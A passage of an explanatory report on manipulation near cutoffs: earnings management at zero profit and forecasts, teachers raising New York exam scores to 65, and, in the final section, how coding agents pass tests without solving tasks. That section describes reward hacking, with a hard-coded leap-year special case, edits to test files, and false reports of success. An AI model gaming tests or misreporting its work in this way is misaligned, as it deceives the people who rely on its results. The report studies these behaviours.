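Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*, added a third cutoff, the average forecast of the analysts who follow a company. They studied more than 100,000 quarterly reports from 5,387 companies between 1974 and 1996, using earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) in cents. At each cutoff, they measured how far the jump in the number of reports exceeded what the neighbouring values predicted, with a statistic that rarely exceeds 2 by chance. It was 6.6 at the earnings of the same quarter a year before, 5.6 at the analysts' forecast and 4.4 at a profit of one cent a share. It was 3.8 for the separate jump between losing one cent a share and breaking even.

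These values show how certain each break is, but they are weak evidence of which cutoff managers care about most. To rank the cutoffs, Degeorge and colleagues checked for each break separately among companies that had met another cutoff and companies that had missed it. The break at a one-cent profit appeared in every group. The break at last year's earnings disappeared among companies that made a loss, and the break at the forecast appeared only among companies that had met both of the other cutoffs. A company that makes a loss apparently gains little by losing slightly less than it did the year before. Unlike the other two cutoffs, the forecast can be lowered by managers if they persuade analysts to expect less. They can then meet it without changing their earnings.

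Fairly few companies report earnings right next to zero. Burgstahler and Chuk sorted about 150,000 annual results from 1990 to 2009 by profit as a share of the company's market value. The narrow interval just above zero contained 762 more results than the one just below it. Moving one company from the lower interval to the upper one changes that gap by two, so 381 moves, or about one result in 400, would account for all of it. Gibbs, Simcoe and Waguespack estimated that 15.5% of annual results had moved from loss to profit, which is about 60 times that share. Most of their estimate depends on a fitted curve far from zero, where no break is visible.

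### Borrowing from next year

Degeorge and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-year model. An executive knows this year's true earnings, $L_1$, and can add an amount $M$ to them, but pays for it out of next year's earnings, $L_2$. The reported figures are

$$R_1=L_1+M,\qquad R_2=L_2-(e^{M}-1)$$

Adding one unit to this year's earnings takes 1.7 units from next year's, adding two takes 6.4, and adding three takes 19.1. Pay rises by one unit for each unit of reported earnings, with a bonus of 10 units in any year when reported earnings match or beat the previous year's.

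Suppose last year's earnings were zero and true earnings vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10. The executive gains by covering any shortfall of up to about 2.2 units. With a larger shortfall, the bonus isn't worth the damage to next year, so the executive does better to make this year's earnings slightly worse, which lowers next year's target and saves some profit for that year. Jensen's managers did the same when they had no hope of reaching their hurdle. An executive slightly above the cutoff also holds some profit back, so the cluster of results just above the cutoff includes companies that understated their earnings.

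In this model, the loss of next year's earnings limits cheating, as guilt did in the model by Cadsby, Song and Tapon. Even managers with no conscience would cheat most after a near miss, because covering a small shortfall takes little from next year's earnings. The second view, that a near miss is a temptation in itself, has a different role here, because Degeorge and colleagues use prospect theory partly to explain why investors and boards treat a small loss so differently from a small profit. That difference gives managers a reason to avoid a narrow miss even if they feel nothing about it themselves.

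### Discretion, real changes and fraud

A manager facing a small loss has several ways to turn it into a profit. Booking a sale that never happened is fraud, but most of the other ways are legal. Accounts contain many estimates, such as the share of sales that customers will fail to pay for. Lowering that estimate from 3% to 2.8% raises profit immediately, and the rules allow it if both figures are defensible. The manager could also change the business itself, by postponing maintenance and training or by cutting prices to bring sales forward. The profit is then real, though the company may be worse off later.

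Researchers call all of these practices *earnings management*, and they all produce the same bunching just above zero, but only some are overstatements as this report defines them. The hard cases involve estimates, because a figure that an honest accountant might have chosen can still mislead if the manager chose it only to get past zero.

IR Magazine's *One in five firms intentionally misrepresents earnings, say CFOs* (2016) describes a survey of 375 finance chiefs, who believed that up to a fifth of companies intentionally misrepresent their earnings within the accounting rules. They put the typical distortion at about 10 cents per dollar and thought that a third of these companies understated their earnings, as the two-year model would predict for some of them. They were guessing about other people's companies, but Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked finance chiefs about their own choices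 and found managers willing to accept real costs to meet a benchmark. Roychowdhury's *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* found unusual patterns in the operations of companies with small profits. Further tests suggested that an effort to avoid losses explained these patterns better than a normal response to business conditions.

Evidence of accounting adjustments is harder to find. Researchers usually look for it in accruals, the part of profit that the company has not yet received or paid in cash. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, started from a standard formula for the accruals a company would normally have:

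$$\text{Accruals}=a+b_1(\Delta\text{Sales}-\Delta\text{Receivables})+b_2\,\text{Property}+\varepsilon$$

Receivables are what customers owe, and property includes plant and equipment. The formula predicts accruals from these and from sales growth, and researchers treat the remainder, $\varepsilon$, as the result of managers' discretion. If companies had used accounting adjustments to get above zero, those with small profits should have larger remainders than those with small losses. Dechow and colleagues found that both groups had high remainders, with little difference between them. The break at zero was also no smaller among companies whose remainders had lowered their profit.

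This is only weak evidence against accounting adjustments as the main cause. The standard formula explained only 9% of the variation in accruals, and an improved version explained 20%, so most of the remainder, which the researchers call discretionary, is probably ordinary business. A shift just large enough to cross zero would be easy to miss in so much noise. The remainder did tend to be large in 48 cases where regulators had alleged inflated earnings, but those cases were extreme. Some of the companies with small losses may also have tried to push their earnings above zero and failed. In a second version of Degeorge and colleagues' model, executives adjust earnings before knowing the exact figure, and a few still end up just below the cutoff.

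Degiannakis et al. removed the estimated discretionary part from each company's earnings and found no break in what was left. This is weak evidence against Dechow and colleagues, because subtracting any noisy quantity blurs a sharp break. The break might have vanished even if the estimates had nothing to do with managers' choices.

A better test is to look for the repayment, as with the sumo wrestlers. Degeorge and colleagues sorted companies by the change in their annual earnings per share from the year before, keeping only those whose final-quarter earnings had not fallen.

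| Earnings per share compared with the year before | Companies' annual results | Average change the next year | Median change the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 cents lower | 1,143 | +9.5 cents | +13 cents |
| Equal, or up to 4 cents higher | 2,220 | +7.1 cents | +8 cents |
| 5 to 9 cents higher | 3,688 | +6.5 cents | +9 cents |
| 10 to 14 cents higher | 4,049 | +9.4 cents | +12 cents |

Companies that had just reached the previous year's earnings improved less in the following year than companies that had just missed, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But companies that had beaten the cutoff by 5 to 9 cents did about as poorly, although they had less need to borrow from the next year's earnings. This weakens the theory that borrowing explains the difference, though perhaps some of these companies had also borrowed and overshot the cutoff. We also can't tell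 from the later results whether companies changed their accounting or their operations, because a company that puts off maintenance also has to pay for it later.

### Did researchers create the break?

Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued in papers of 2005 and 2009 that managers caused little of the pattern. Burgstahler and Dichev had divided each company's earnings by its market value to compare large companies with small ones. Durtschi and Easton objected that investors pay more for shares in profitable companies. A profit of 10 cents on a $20 share is 0.5% of the share price, while a loss of 10 cents on a $5 share is 2%. Dividing by price therefore places small profits closer to zero than small losses of the same size, which could create a gap just below zero even if no manager had adjusted the earnings. When Durtschi and Easton plotted earnings in dollars, or in cents per share, they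 found no break at zero.

Their second objection was that researchers who divide earnings by market value have to leave out any company without a share price at the start of the year, and those companies are more likely to make losses. Small losses might therefore look rare because companies that made them were left out.

Burgstahler and Chuk's reply to the first objection is mainly about the width of the bins. Durtschi and Easton sorted earnings into $100,000 bins for every company, large or small. In an invented example of the effect, small companies can shift their earnings by up to $20,000 and large ones by up to $2.5 million. Without any shifting, each $20,000 range of earnings near zero would contain 100 small companies, and each $100,000 range would contain 10 large ones. Half of the companies that are close enough below zero to cross it then do so, and spread evenly over an equal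 distance above zero.

| Companies | Bin width | Next bin down | Just below zero | Just above zero | Standardised difference just below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $20,000 | 100 | 50 | 150 | −7.1 |
| Small | $100,000 | 500 | 450 | 550 | −2.8 |
| Large | $100,000 | 5 | 5 | 15 | −1.6 |
| Large | $2.5 million | 250 | 125 | 375 | −11.2 |

Half of the companies within reach of zero cheat in every row, but the $100,000 bin is far too narrow to show this for the large companies and too wide to show it clearly for the small ones.

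Real data show much the same pattern. Burgstahler and Chuk divided companies into four groups by market value, with medians of $7.5 million, $50 million, $235 million and $2 billion. With $100,000 bins, only the second group showed a clear break. When they used bins of $20,000, $100,000, $500,000 and $2.5 million respectively, they found highly significant breaks in all four groups without dividing earnings by anything. They treat the result for the smallest companies as inconclusive, because the peak of that distribution lies just above zero anyway. The smallest companies also dominated Durtschi and Easton's combined histograms. In the one-cent bins around zero earnings per share, companies in the lowest quarter of share prices outnumbered those in the highest by about 80 to one.

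This also explains why Degeorge and colleagues found a break in earnings per share with one-cent bins. They left out the 10% of companies with the lowest share prices and the 10% with the highest. Burgstahler and Chuk found no break among companies with shares below $1. Many of those companies were in financial trouble and had little to gain from reporting a small profit.

Burgstahler and Chuk based their bin widths on earlier research and on how large an error auditors usually tolerate, but they had some freedom, so they could have picked widths that gave them a break. Degiannakis et al. avoid this problem with a test that needs no bins, and they still find breaks at zero in both scaled and unscaled earnings. Lahr's smoothing method had made many breaks in earlier studies much less significant, so the strength of the evidence depends on the method, but whether a break exists doesn't seem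 to.

Burgstahler and Chuk also checked how much of the gap share prices could explain. Companies with small losses had cheaper shares than companies with small profits, but only in the lowest quarter of share prices. That quarter accounted for 80 of the 762 extra results above zero. The price difference was concentrated among companies with shares below $1, which accounted for only 13 of the extra results.

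Leaving out companies without share prices does not explain the break either. If 75 companies with share prices fall just below zero and 175 just above, the ratio is 2.3. Adding companies without share prices, split evenly with 125 on each side, reduces the ratio to 1.5, but the break among companies with prices does not depend on leaving the others out. When Burgstahler and Chuk grouped companies by sales, which requires no share price, the three groups with higher sales had significant breaks with or without the companies that lacked prices.

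### Taxes and special items

In 2007, Beaver, McNichols and Nelson proposed a different explanation, based on taxes and special items (unusual gains or charges, such as the cost of closing a factory). Tax brings profitable companies' earnings closer to zero, while companies that make losses often get little or nothing back. Suppose there are 100 companies in every $1 million of pre-tax earnings on either side of zero. With a 35% tax on profits and no refund for losses, a pre-tax profit of $1.54 million becomes $1 million after tax. The first $1 million of after-tax profit then holds 154 companies, while the first $1 million of losses still holds 100. The standardised-difference test would show a shortage just below zero, because the neighbouring bins average 127 companies, even though no company had managed its earnings.

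Taxes alone, however, can produce only a step at zero, with as many companies just below it as further down. Special items are the more serious part of the argument because they can produce a hole, with fewer companies just below zero than further down. They tend to be large charges that push a company with poor results from a small loss to a big one.

One way to test these explanations is to compare two measures of profit that share the same taxes, special items and scaling but differ in how much people care about them. In 2007, Jacob and Jorgensen compared companies' official financial years with other runs of four consecutive quarters. Executives' bonuses and newspaper headlines depend on the financial year, while hardly anyone looks at, say, the twelve months to the end of the second quarter. The break appeared for financial years but not for the other periods, which is hard to explain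 by taxes or share prices.

In 2013, Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler compared the earnings that companies had first reported with the corrected figures they published in connection with shareholder lawsuits. The breaks in the original figures were absent from the corrected ones. False figures, rather than taxes or scaling, evidently produced the breaks at these companies, though companies sued over their accounts are a poor guide to how common cheating is.

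### When oversight changed

If researchers' methods had created the break, stricter supervision of companies should not remove it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 in response to accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, allows a test of this. The Act set up a board to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to companies they audit. It also required chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify the accounts, with severe penalties for misstatements, and required companies to report on their internal controls.

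Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found a break at zero in annual earnings in every year but one from 1976 to 2002, and in none from 2003 to 2012. They also found that critics' explanations accounted for neither the break nor its disappearance. The break disappeared even though researchers still divided earnings by market value and companies still paid tax, which is strong evidence against the idea that it was only an artefact. The estimate by Gibbs and colleagues therefore combines 11 years with a break and 16 years mostly without one.

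It is less clear whether the Act itself removed the break. Dechow and colleagues found that the breaks at zero and at last year's earnings had already shrunk by 2000, two years before the Act passed. They suggested that changes to stock-exchange rules had played a part. Exchanges had required companies to be profitable before listing, which kept small losses out of the data, and changing those rules would let them in. A 2022 study by Chardonnens and colleagues attributed part of the early decline to the many internet companies that joined the stock market in the late 1990s. New companies with hardly any sales make losses whatever their managers do, so they add to the loss side of the distribution even if older companies behave as before.

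Chardonnens and Wallmeier (2024), in *Kinked accounting?*, tracked the break at zero year by year from 1988 to 2019. They left out companies with very low sales and matched the mix of industries in Europe and the United States. The break gradually shrank and then disappeared in the American data, but it stayed about the same size in 50,625 annual results from Europe. The European Union's own reforms, stricter rules for auditors that took effect in 2008 and 2016, made no visible difference.

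The European results make it less likely that the American break vanished because of some worldwide change, such as investors losing interest in small losses. They are also consistent with Sarbanes-Oxley having had an effect, since the European rules put less weight on internal controls and executives' personal responsibility. But the countries differ in other ways too. The European break was larger in countries with code-based legal systems and in cultures less comfortable with uncertainty. Japan adopted rules similar to Sarbanes-Oxley for financial years starting from April 2008, and its break also remained. Either the Japanese rules were weaker or Japanese managers had stronger reasons to avoid reporting a loss.

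Quarterly reports allow a comparison within the United States, because the Act covers them but they do not have to be audited. An analysis published in 2025 compared about 830,000 quarterly results with 223,000 annual ones from 1980 to 2020. After the Act, the break at zero disappeared from the annual results but remained in the quarterly ones. Just below zero, the standardised difference for quarterly results went from −32.9 before the Act to −9.7 afterwards, still far beyond chance. Quarterly results give larger values because there are four times as many reports. After allowing for this, the analysis still found that the quarterly break declined less than the annual one. Using profits before tax or before special items made little difference to most of the results, though in one version of the test for special items, the difference between the two declines was no longer significant.

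The comparison suggests that auditors matter, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the break in quarterly earnings also shrank a great deal without audits. After 2013 it largely disappeared. That later change could be a delayed effect of the Act, a result of tighter supervision after the financial crisis, or a sign that investors had stopped caring much whether earnings were above zero.

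Managers may also have switched to another cutoff, analysts' forecasts. Dechow and colleagues had noticed that the break at forecasts was growing while the other two shrank. In the 2025 analysis, more companies than expected still beat forecasts by a small margin after the Act, in both annual and quarterly reports. So the disappearance of the annual break at zero is weak evidence that managers stopped adjusting their earnings.

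### Rounding up to the next cent

The forecast that matters to investors is usually in whole cents per share, and companies round their earnings per share to the nearest cent, which creates a cutoff at every half cent. A company with 100 million shares and a profit of $12.44 million has earned 12.44 cents a share and reports 12. Another $60,000, about half of one percent of its profit, would bring it to 12.5 cents, which it could report as 13. A company with the same number of shares that had earned 12.1 cents a share would need another $400,000 to reach 12.5.

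In *Quadrophobia* (2009), Joseph Grundfest and Nadya Malenko calculated companies' earnings per share to a tenth of a cent and counted the final digits. If companies didn't manipulate their earnings, each digit should appear about equally often. They found too few 4s, the digit that needs the smallest increase to round up. Companies that had avoided 4s in the past were more likely to correct their accounts later, and more likely to face lawsuits and action by regulators.

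Extra effort is a poor explanation for the missing 4s. Unlike a runner who can see the clock and speed up, a manager rarely knows a quarter's profit to a tenth of a cent per share until the quarter is over. By then it is too late to sell more or spend less, and only the accounting entries can still change. Some of those changes may be lawful choices between reasonable estimates. Scaling cannot explain the pattern either, because these figures are not divided by share price, and there is no reason taxes would make the digit 4 less common.

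Similar breaks appear at round numbers. Burgstahler and Chuk examined the ten multiples of 10 cents from $0.10 to $1.00 a share and found significantly too few results just below seven of them and significantly too many at nine of them, with a particularly clear break at $1.00. In 1988, Charles Carslaw found too many zeros and too few nines as the second digit of New Zealand companies' profits, as if managers had nudged $19 million up to $20 million. Jacob Thomas found the same pattern among profitable American companies in 1989. He found the opposite among companies with losses, for which a loss of $19 million looks better than one of $20 million, and a harmless habit of rounding would not produce this reversal.

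The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies' public accounts, has punished some companies for this kind of adjustment. In 2022 it settled a case against Rollins, a pest-control company. According to the SEC, Rollins reduced its accounting reserves, the amounts it sets aside for expected costs, without a proper basis in one quarter of 2016 and one of 2017. The reductions were large enough to round its earnings per share up to the next cent and meet analysts' forecasts. Rollins paid $8 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case came from a programme in which the SEC searches company data for signs of managed earnings and then obtains internal records, which academic researchers almost never see.

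## Exam scores just above the pass mark

Exam scores can be easier to interpret than company earnings, because researchers often know who graded the papers and which scores the graders could have changed. A teacher who raises a 64 to a passing 65 also has less to gain than a manager who turns a small loss into a profit, because the teacher is helping someone else pass rather than protecting their own pay and reputation.

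### How teachers graded the Regents exams

In the years Dee and colleagues studied, New York's high-school students had to pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate. A score of 65 counted towards the standard Regents diploma, and older cohorts could get a more basic diploma with 55. In maths and science, state rules required the school's own teachers to rescore every paper that got between 60 and 64, and principals could order the same for papers between 50 and 54.

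The data cover 1,629,910 exam papers by 514,632 New York City students from the school years 2003–04 to 2009–10. Dee and colleagues fitted a separate smooth curve for each subject and exam date, leaving out a range of scores around each cutoff that they chose using the grading rules. The range began at 50 for the cutoff of 55 and at 60 for the cutoff of 65. In maths and science it usually ended at the cutoff, because teachers could award partial credit until a paper reached exactly that score. In English it ended a few points above the cutoff, because one more point on an essay typically added four points to the final score, turning a 63 into a 67.

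The missing and excess totals matched here, though nothing forced them to. This makes the estimate more trustworthy than the one Gibbs, Simcoe and Waguespack made for company earnings, where a computer search chose the range and required the totals to match. Averaging the two exam totals gives an estimate that scores were raised on 5.7% of all exam papers and 43.9% of those in the range.

Student effort is a poor explanation for the cluster of scores just above the pass mark. Students could not aim for exactly 65, because only the graders had the chart that converted raw points into final scores. Younger pupils in the city also took maths and English tests with important cutoffs, but the state graded those centrally, and their scores did not cluster just above the cutoffs.

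### What happened when the rules changed

In February 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* reported the odd pattern in the scores. In May, the state ordered schools to stop rescoring papers. In 2012, about half of the city's high schools joined a trial in which teachers from other schools graded the June exams at central sites. By June 2013, every high school in the city used central grading. The table shows the estimated share of papers near the 65 cutoff whose scores teachers raised.

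| June exams | Schools that joined the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010: own school grades, with rescoring | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011: own school grades, no rescoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012: central grading in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013: central grading everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The 2010 figures are higher than the 2004–2010 average partly because the 65 cutoff had become more important as the state phased out the basic diploma.

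The share of papers raised fell by more than three-quarters in 2011. If students had been reaching 65 through extra effort, the ban on rescoring would have made no difference. But the newspaper reports had come out a few months earlier and may have frightened teachers who would otherwise have ignored the ban, so the fall doesn't show how much the ban achieved by itself.

The 2012 trial avoids this problem. Teachers at all the schools had seen the same publicity and were under the same ban on rescoring, but only the trial schools sent their papers elsewhere for grading. Manipulation almost vanished at the trial schools and hardly changed at the others. City officials did not use a formula to choose the trial schools, but students at the two groups of schools had similar earlier test scores. This is cleaner evidence than the disappearance of the earnings break after Sarbanes-Oxley, because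 that law applied to all American public companies at once. The trial doesn't show whether central grading would have worked without the ban, since no school used central grading while rescoring was still allowed.

### Correcting mistakes or giving marks away

A teacher might object that a 64 is only one grader's opinion. Essays are hard to mark consistently, so a second grader might well have given the paper 65, and rescoring is meant to catch such mistakes.

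Grading errors can be common. *Failed exam in grading matura exams*, a 2025 report by Poland's national audit office (NIK), describes a 2023 training session at which more than half of the examiners wrongly marked sample answers to each of two biology questions. Second examiners in the Poznań district checked a tenth of the papers and found errors that changed the result in 54% of the biology papers they reviewed.

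Honest rescoring, however, would leave a different pattern from the one in New York. Suppose 100 papers receive each score from 59 to 65, and teachers rescore those from 60 to 64. Honest teachers might raise 20 papers at each of those scores by a point, lower 20 by a point and leave 60 unchanged. The last column shows the result if they instead raise 44 of the 100 papers at each of those scores to exactly 65.

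| Score | First marking | After honest rescoring | After lifting papers to 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| 60 | 100 | 80 | 56 |
| 61 | 100 | 100 | 56 |
| 62 | 100 | 100 | 56 |
| 63 | 100 | 100 | 56 |
| 64 | 100 | 80 | 56 |
| 65 | 100 | 120 | 320 |

Honest rescoring creates a small excess of papers on both sides of the range. In the real maths and science results, almost all the excess was at exactly 55 and 65, with none just below the range. The missing papers came from across the range below each cutoff.

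The English papers support the same conclusion. One more point on an essay usually raised a 60 to a 64, which was still a fail. If teachers had been correcting mistakes wherever they found them, some 60s would have become 64s and partly filled the gap at 64. Dee and colleagues found no sign of this, and if anything the gap was slightly larger at 64 than at the scores below it. Teachers apparently seldom added a point when the student would still fail.

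One-sided correction is harder to rule out. A teacher might search a failing paper for credit the first grader missed, find some, and stop at 65. Each added point could be defensible, but nobody searches the papers that scored 65 for unearned points, so scores overall are too high. The player who recounts only after counting eight words makes the same kind of error. Dee and colleagues regard one-sided correction as manipulation described another way. It produces overstatements in this report's sense, but it is less clearly dishonest than inventing marks.

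Some of what happened in New York was probably worse than one-sided correction. The June 2001 chemistry exam was entirely multiple choice, so graders couldn't raise scores by reading essays generously. Scores still jumped at 55 and 65, although by less than on similar exams with written answers. Someone probably caused these jumps by changing or filling in answers.

Teachers also seem to have considered more than the exam answers. Most differences between groups of students near a cutoff were small, but teachers were somewhat less likely to raise the score of a student with a behavioural violation or more than 20 absences than that of a better-behaved student at the same school. Rereading an essay gives no reason for this difference, but a teacher may have felt that the exam understated what a reliable student knew. In a 2016 study of Swedish national maths tests, Rebecca Diamond and Petra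 Persson also found bunching just above the grade cutoffs, and concluded that teachers tended to help students who had had a bad day.

Raising a good student's score after a bad day might make it a better measure of what the student knows, but teachers who do this only near a cutoff correct very few of the errors. Suppose a student who usually scores 75 gets 63, and a teacher raises it to the cutoff of 65. The new score is still 10 points below the student's usual score. If the same student had scored 58, the error would have been larger, but the teacher would probably have left the score alone.

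### Why cheat for someone else?

A student's frustration at missing by one point cannot explain this cheating, because the student doesn't grade the paper or report the score. The second view could still apply if teachers feel sympathy for students who narrowly fail, rather than disappointment of their own, or if they find one extra point easier to excuse than ten.

The English exam also nearly separates the shortfall from the size of the lie, which the word games could not do. Papers with 61, 62, 63 or 64 typically needed one more essay point to pass, while a paper with 60 needed two. The distribution suggests that teachers raised 60s much less readily, but the gap in the distribution was only slightly larger at 64 than at the other scores. So the number of false points seems to have mattered more than how close the student came to passing, as the guilt model of the first view predicts.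 In maths and science, however, the missing papers were spread fairly evenly from 60 to 64, even though a 60 needed more extra credit than a 64. Teachers had to look at all of these papers again under the rescoring rule, and that opportunity may have mattered more than the size of the change. Both comparisons rely on the shape of the score charts, since nobody knows which individual papers teachers changed.

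The benefit to teachers is less obvious. Dee and colleagues tested whether schools under more pressure cheated more. At the time, the federal law No Child Left Behind set targets for schools, and New York City began grading each school from A to F, both based partly on Regents results. In a separate experiment, the city randomly chose some schools for a bonus scheme worth up to $3,000 for each unionised member of staff, also based partly on Regents results.

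| Comparison | Papers raised, more pressure or reward | Papers raised, less pressure or reward |
|---|---|---|
| After and before the two rating systems | 42.4% | 60.0% |
| Schools that had missed and met federal targets | 44.1% | 43.8% |
| Schools the city graded D or F, and A or B | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Schools with and without the bonus scheme | 41.3% | 44.2% |

The shares are for papers near a cutoff. None of the comparisons suggests that pressure or money increased the cheating. The bonus experiment is the most convincing, because the schools that could earn the money were chosen at random. But the bonus depended on the whole school's results, including attendance, so raising one paper's score did little to help a teacher earn it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what teachers would do if they were paid for each extra pass.

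Incentives do affect cheating elsewhere. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt reported in 2003 that cheating occurred in about 5% of Chicago's elementary-school classrooms and responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. In southern Italy, Joshua Angrist, Erich Battistin and Daniela Vuri traced manipulated scores to teachers who carelessly copied out students' answers, so a teacher can distort results without wanting to help anyone.

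New York's teachers also raised scores on optional exams in chemistry, physics and advanced maths, which could earn students a more prestigious diploma. They raised 37.3% of the papers near the 65 cutoff, almost as large a share as on the required exams, so getting students a diploma was not their only concern.

Local custom explains much of the variation in how often teachers raised scores. Every school seems to have done it, but the share of near-cutoff papers raised varied from 24% at the 10th-percentile school to 56% at the 90th-percentile school. The share also varied between departments within a school. The same teachers probably graded both history exams, and schools that raised many papers in one tended to raise many in the other. For most other pairs of subjects, the rates were only weakly related.

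Staff turnover gives better evidence that particular groups of teachers sustained the custom. Dee and colleagues compared each department's rate in 2004–2006 with its rate in 2007–2009. A department that had been 10 percentage points above average would later be expected to be about 9 points above it if all its teachers had stayed, but less than 1 point above it if all had been replaced. The pattern held among departments within the same school, so a change of principal is unlikely to explain it.

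A custom can keep cheating going without explaining why people started. Dee and colleagues think teachers most likely wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. They infer this mainly by ruling out other motives, and nobody asked the graders why they did it. Teachers might also have wanted to avoid arguing with parents or teaching the same student again.

### Anonymous papers in Poland

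Sympathy for familiar students may not fully explain bunching just above the pass mark. In the Polish *matura*, the school-leaving exam, teachers from other schools mark the written papers without seeing the students' names. Yet Krawczyk (2016) reports in an unpublished study, *Student's gender affects evaluation of matriculation exams*, that scores just below the pass mark were very rare in some subjects. Krawczyk's explanation is that examiners often raise such scores.

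Examiners have plenty of room to lift a score to the pass mark, which is 30% in the compulsory subjects. In the 2024 basic-level Polish exam, that was 18 points out of 60, and the essay was worth 35 (Romerowicz, Łapińska and colleagues, 2024, *Sprawozdanie za rok 2024*). The head of each regional exam board appoints the registered examiners who mark the papers, according to CKE (2023), the central exam board. An examiner who adds up 17 points knows that one more mark on the essay would be a pass. Unlike a New York teacher, this examiner isn't helping a student they know or their own school, but they may dislike failing a stranger by one point.

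A more innocent possibility is that reviews may have emptied the scores just below the pass mark, because students who have just failed have a strong reason to ask for one, unlike students who have just passed. This explanation works only if the data include scores corrected after the results came out. NIK found that a quarter of the papers reviewed at students' request between 2021 and 2024 had the wrong mark. The reviewed papers were only about 1% of all papers, and students presumably asked for a review when they expected to gain, so the error rate among other papers may be much lower. Marking errors alone would not explain the missing scores if they went in both directions.

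Krawczyk also found that weak female students were slightly more likely to pass than comparable male students, with the reverse among better students. Names on the papers can't account for that, but examiners might infer a student's sex from handwriting or from Polish grammar, which often reveals it. The Polish evidence is weaker than New York's because no reform separates examiners' leniency from other causes. It is also at least ten years old, so it is weak evidence of how examiners treated the 324,468 candidates in basic-level Polish counted in OKE Kraków's *Wstępne informacje o wynikach egzaminu maturalnego przeprowadzonego w terminie głównym* (2026).

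The difference between the two places may come from what graders can see. A grader who knows that a paper is one mark short of passing can help a stranger as easily as a favourite student. If different people marked each question and nobody saw the total until the end, no grader would know which papers were just short of passing.

### What a raised score does for the student

Students whose scores teachers raised may differ from other students in ways that affect their later lives, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Dee and colleagues instead used the reforms to compare students who scored in the range around 65 before and after 2011. They used students with higher scores to account for other changes over those years.

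After the reforms, students in the range became 27.2 percentage points less likely to pass at the first attempt and 4.6 points less likely to graduate. If the fall in graduation came entirely from the students who no longer got a raised score, their chance of graduating fell by an average of 4.6 divided by 0.272, or about 17 percentage points. The estimate was 16.7 points in the published 2019 version of the study and 21.9 in a 2016 draft, so it depends somewhat on the method.

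A raised score also had a drawback, making students 9.8 percentage points less likely to complete the courses for the advanced diploma. This estimate is less certain, with a p-value of about 0.055. The effect seems to come mainly from maths, where students who failed the introductory exam had to go back over material they needed for later courses.

Dee and colleagues estimate what happened to students who failed because teachers no longer raised their scores. Of every 100, about 50 retook the exam, passed within two years and graduated with an ordinary Regents diploma, so the teacher's help would only have saved them a resit. Another 23 never passed, but would not have graduated anyway. About 17 missed out on a diploma that a raised score would have got them. The remaining 10 passed later and went on to take the advanced courses, and raising their scores would have done them harm.

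In Sweden, Diamond and Persson found that a raised score led to between half a year and a year of extra education. They also found some evidence of higher earnings for weaker students, and no sign of the harm to learning that appeared in New York. They compared students near the cutoffs with students just outside the range where teachers could manipulate scores, which requires stronger assumptions than a comparison based on a reform.

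Stopping cheating can also hurt students who had benefited from it. Oana Borcan, Mikael Lindahl and Andreea Mitrut found that when Romania put cameras in the rooms where students sat its school-leaving exam, fraud fell, but so did poor students' access to university. In other cases, the cheating itself seems to harm students. A 2016 study by Jarod Apperson, Carycruz Bueno and Tim Sass found that students from middle schools where cheating had occurred were more likely to drop out of high school.

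In New York City, raised scores allowed about 1,000 more students to graduate each year. Without the raised scores, the graduation rate among the students in the study would have been 75.6% instead of 76.6%. This calculation leaves out any effect on everyone else, such as employers and colleges giving less weight to a diploma if they know that teachers raise scores to help students pass.

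## How coding agents pass tests without solving the task

New York teachers could raise scores because they graded papers from their own school. Coding agents seldom make the final decision on whether their work passes, but they can usually test it any number of times, and sometimes they can change the tests.

An agent starts with a repository, the folder of files that make up a program, and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. It reads the relevant files, edits the code and runs the test suite. Each test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. If some tests fail, the agent reads the error messages, edits the code and tries again. In the usual arrangement, according to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the task counts as solved if the code then passes a hidden test suite.

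Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School used a simpler version in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Each agent had a private copy of a programming problem and could list, read and write files, run the visible tests and submit its work. The system accepted any program that passed every visible test and rejected all others. The cutoff was therefore passing every visible test, and the shortfall was the number of tests still failing. The instructions forbade special-casing, tampering with the tests and finding a way around them. An agent that could not complete the task was supposed to stop and explain why.

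### Special cases, edited tests and false reports

Suppose an agent has to write a function that gives the number of days in February, and the tests check 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. Its first attempt treats every fourth year as a leap year. This fails only the test for 1900, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The agent could add the missing rule, or it could write this:

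```python
def days_in_february(year):
    if year == 1900:
        return 28
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
```

All four tests now pass, but the function still gives February 2100 a 29th day. A held-out test for 2100 would expose the special case, while one for 2028 would not.

An agent whose code fits the visible tests too closely has not always cheated. It may have made an honest mistake because the tests did not make clear what the user wanted. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports overfitting to visible tests in 30% of the runs the team reviewed, and tampering with tests or their expected answers in 3.7%. The Qwen Team describes these as behaviours that can lead to cheating, so the 30% figure does not measure how often agents cheated.

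An agent that can edit the tests can also pass by changing an expected answer, making a comparison less strict or deleting a test. Some edits are legitimate, since old tests may be wrong once a user has asked for a program to behave differently. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) checks separately for special-casing and for changes to the test files. It counts any change to the test files, even when the final program is correct, as *reward hacking*, the usual name for getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. Merely reading the tests does not count.

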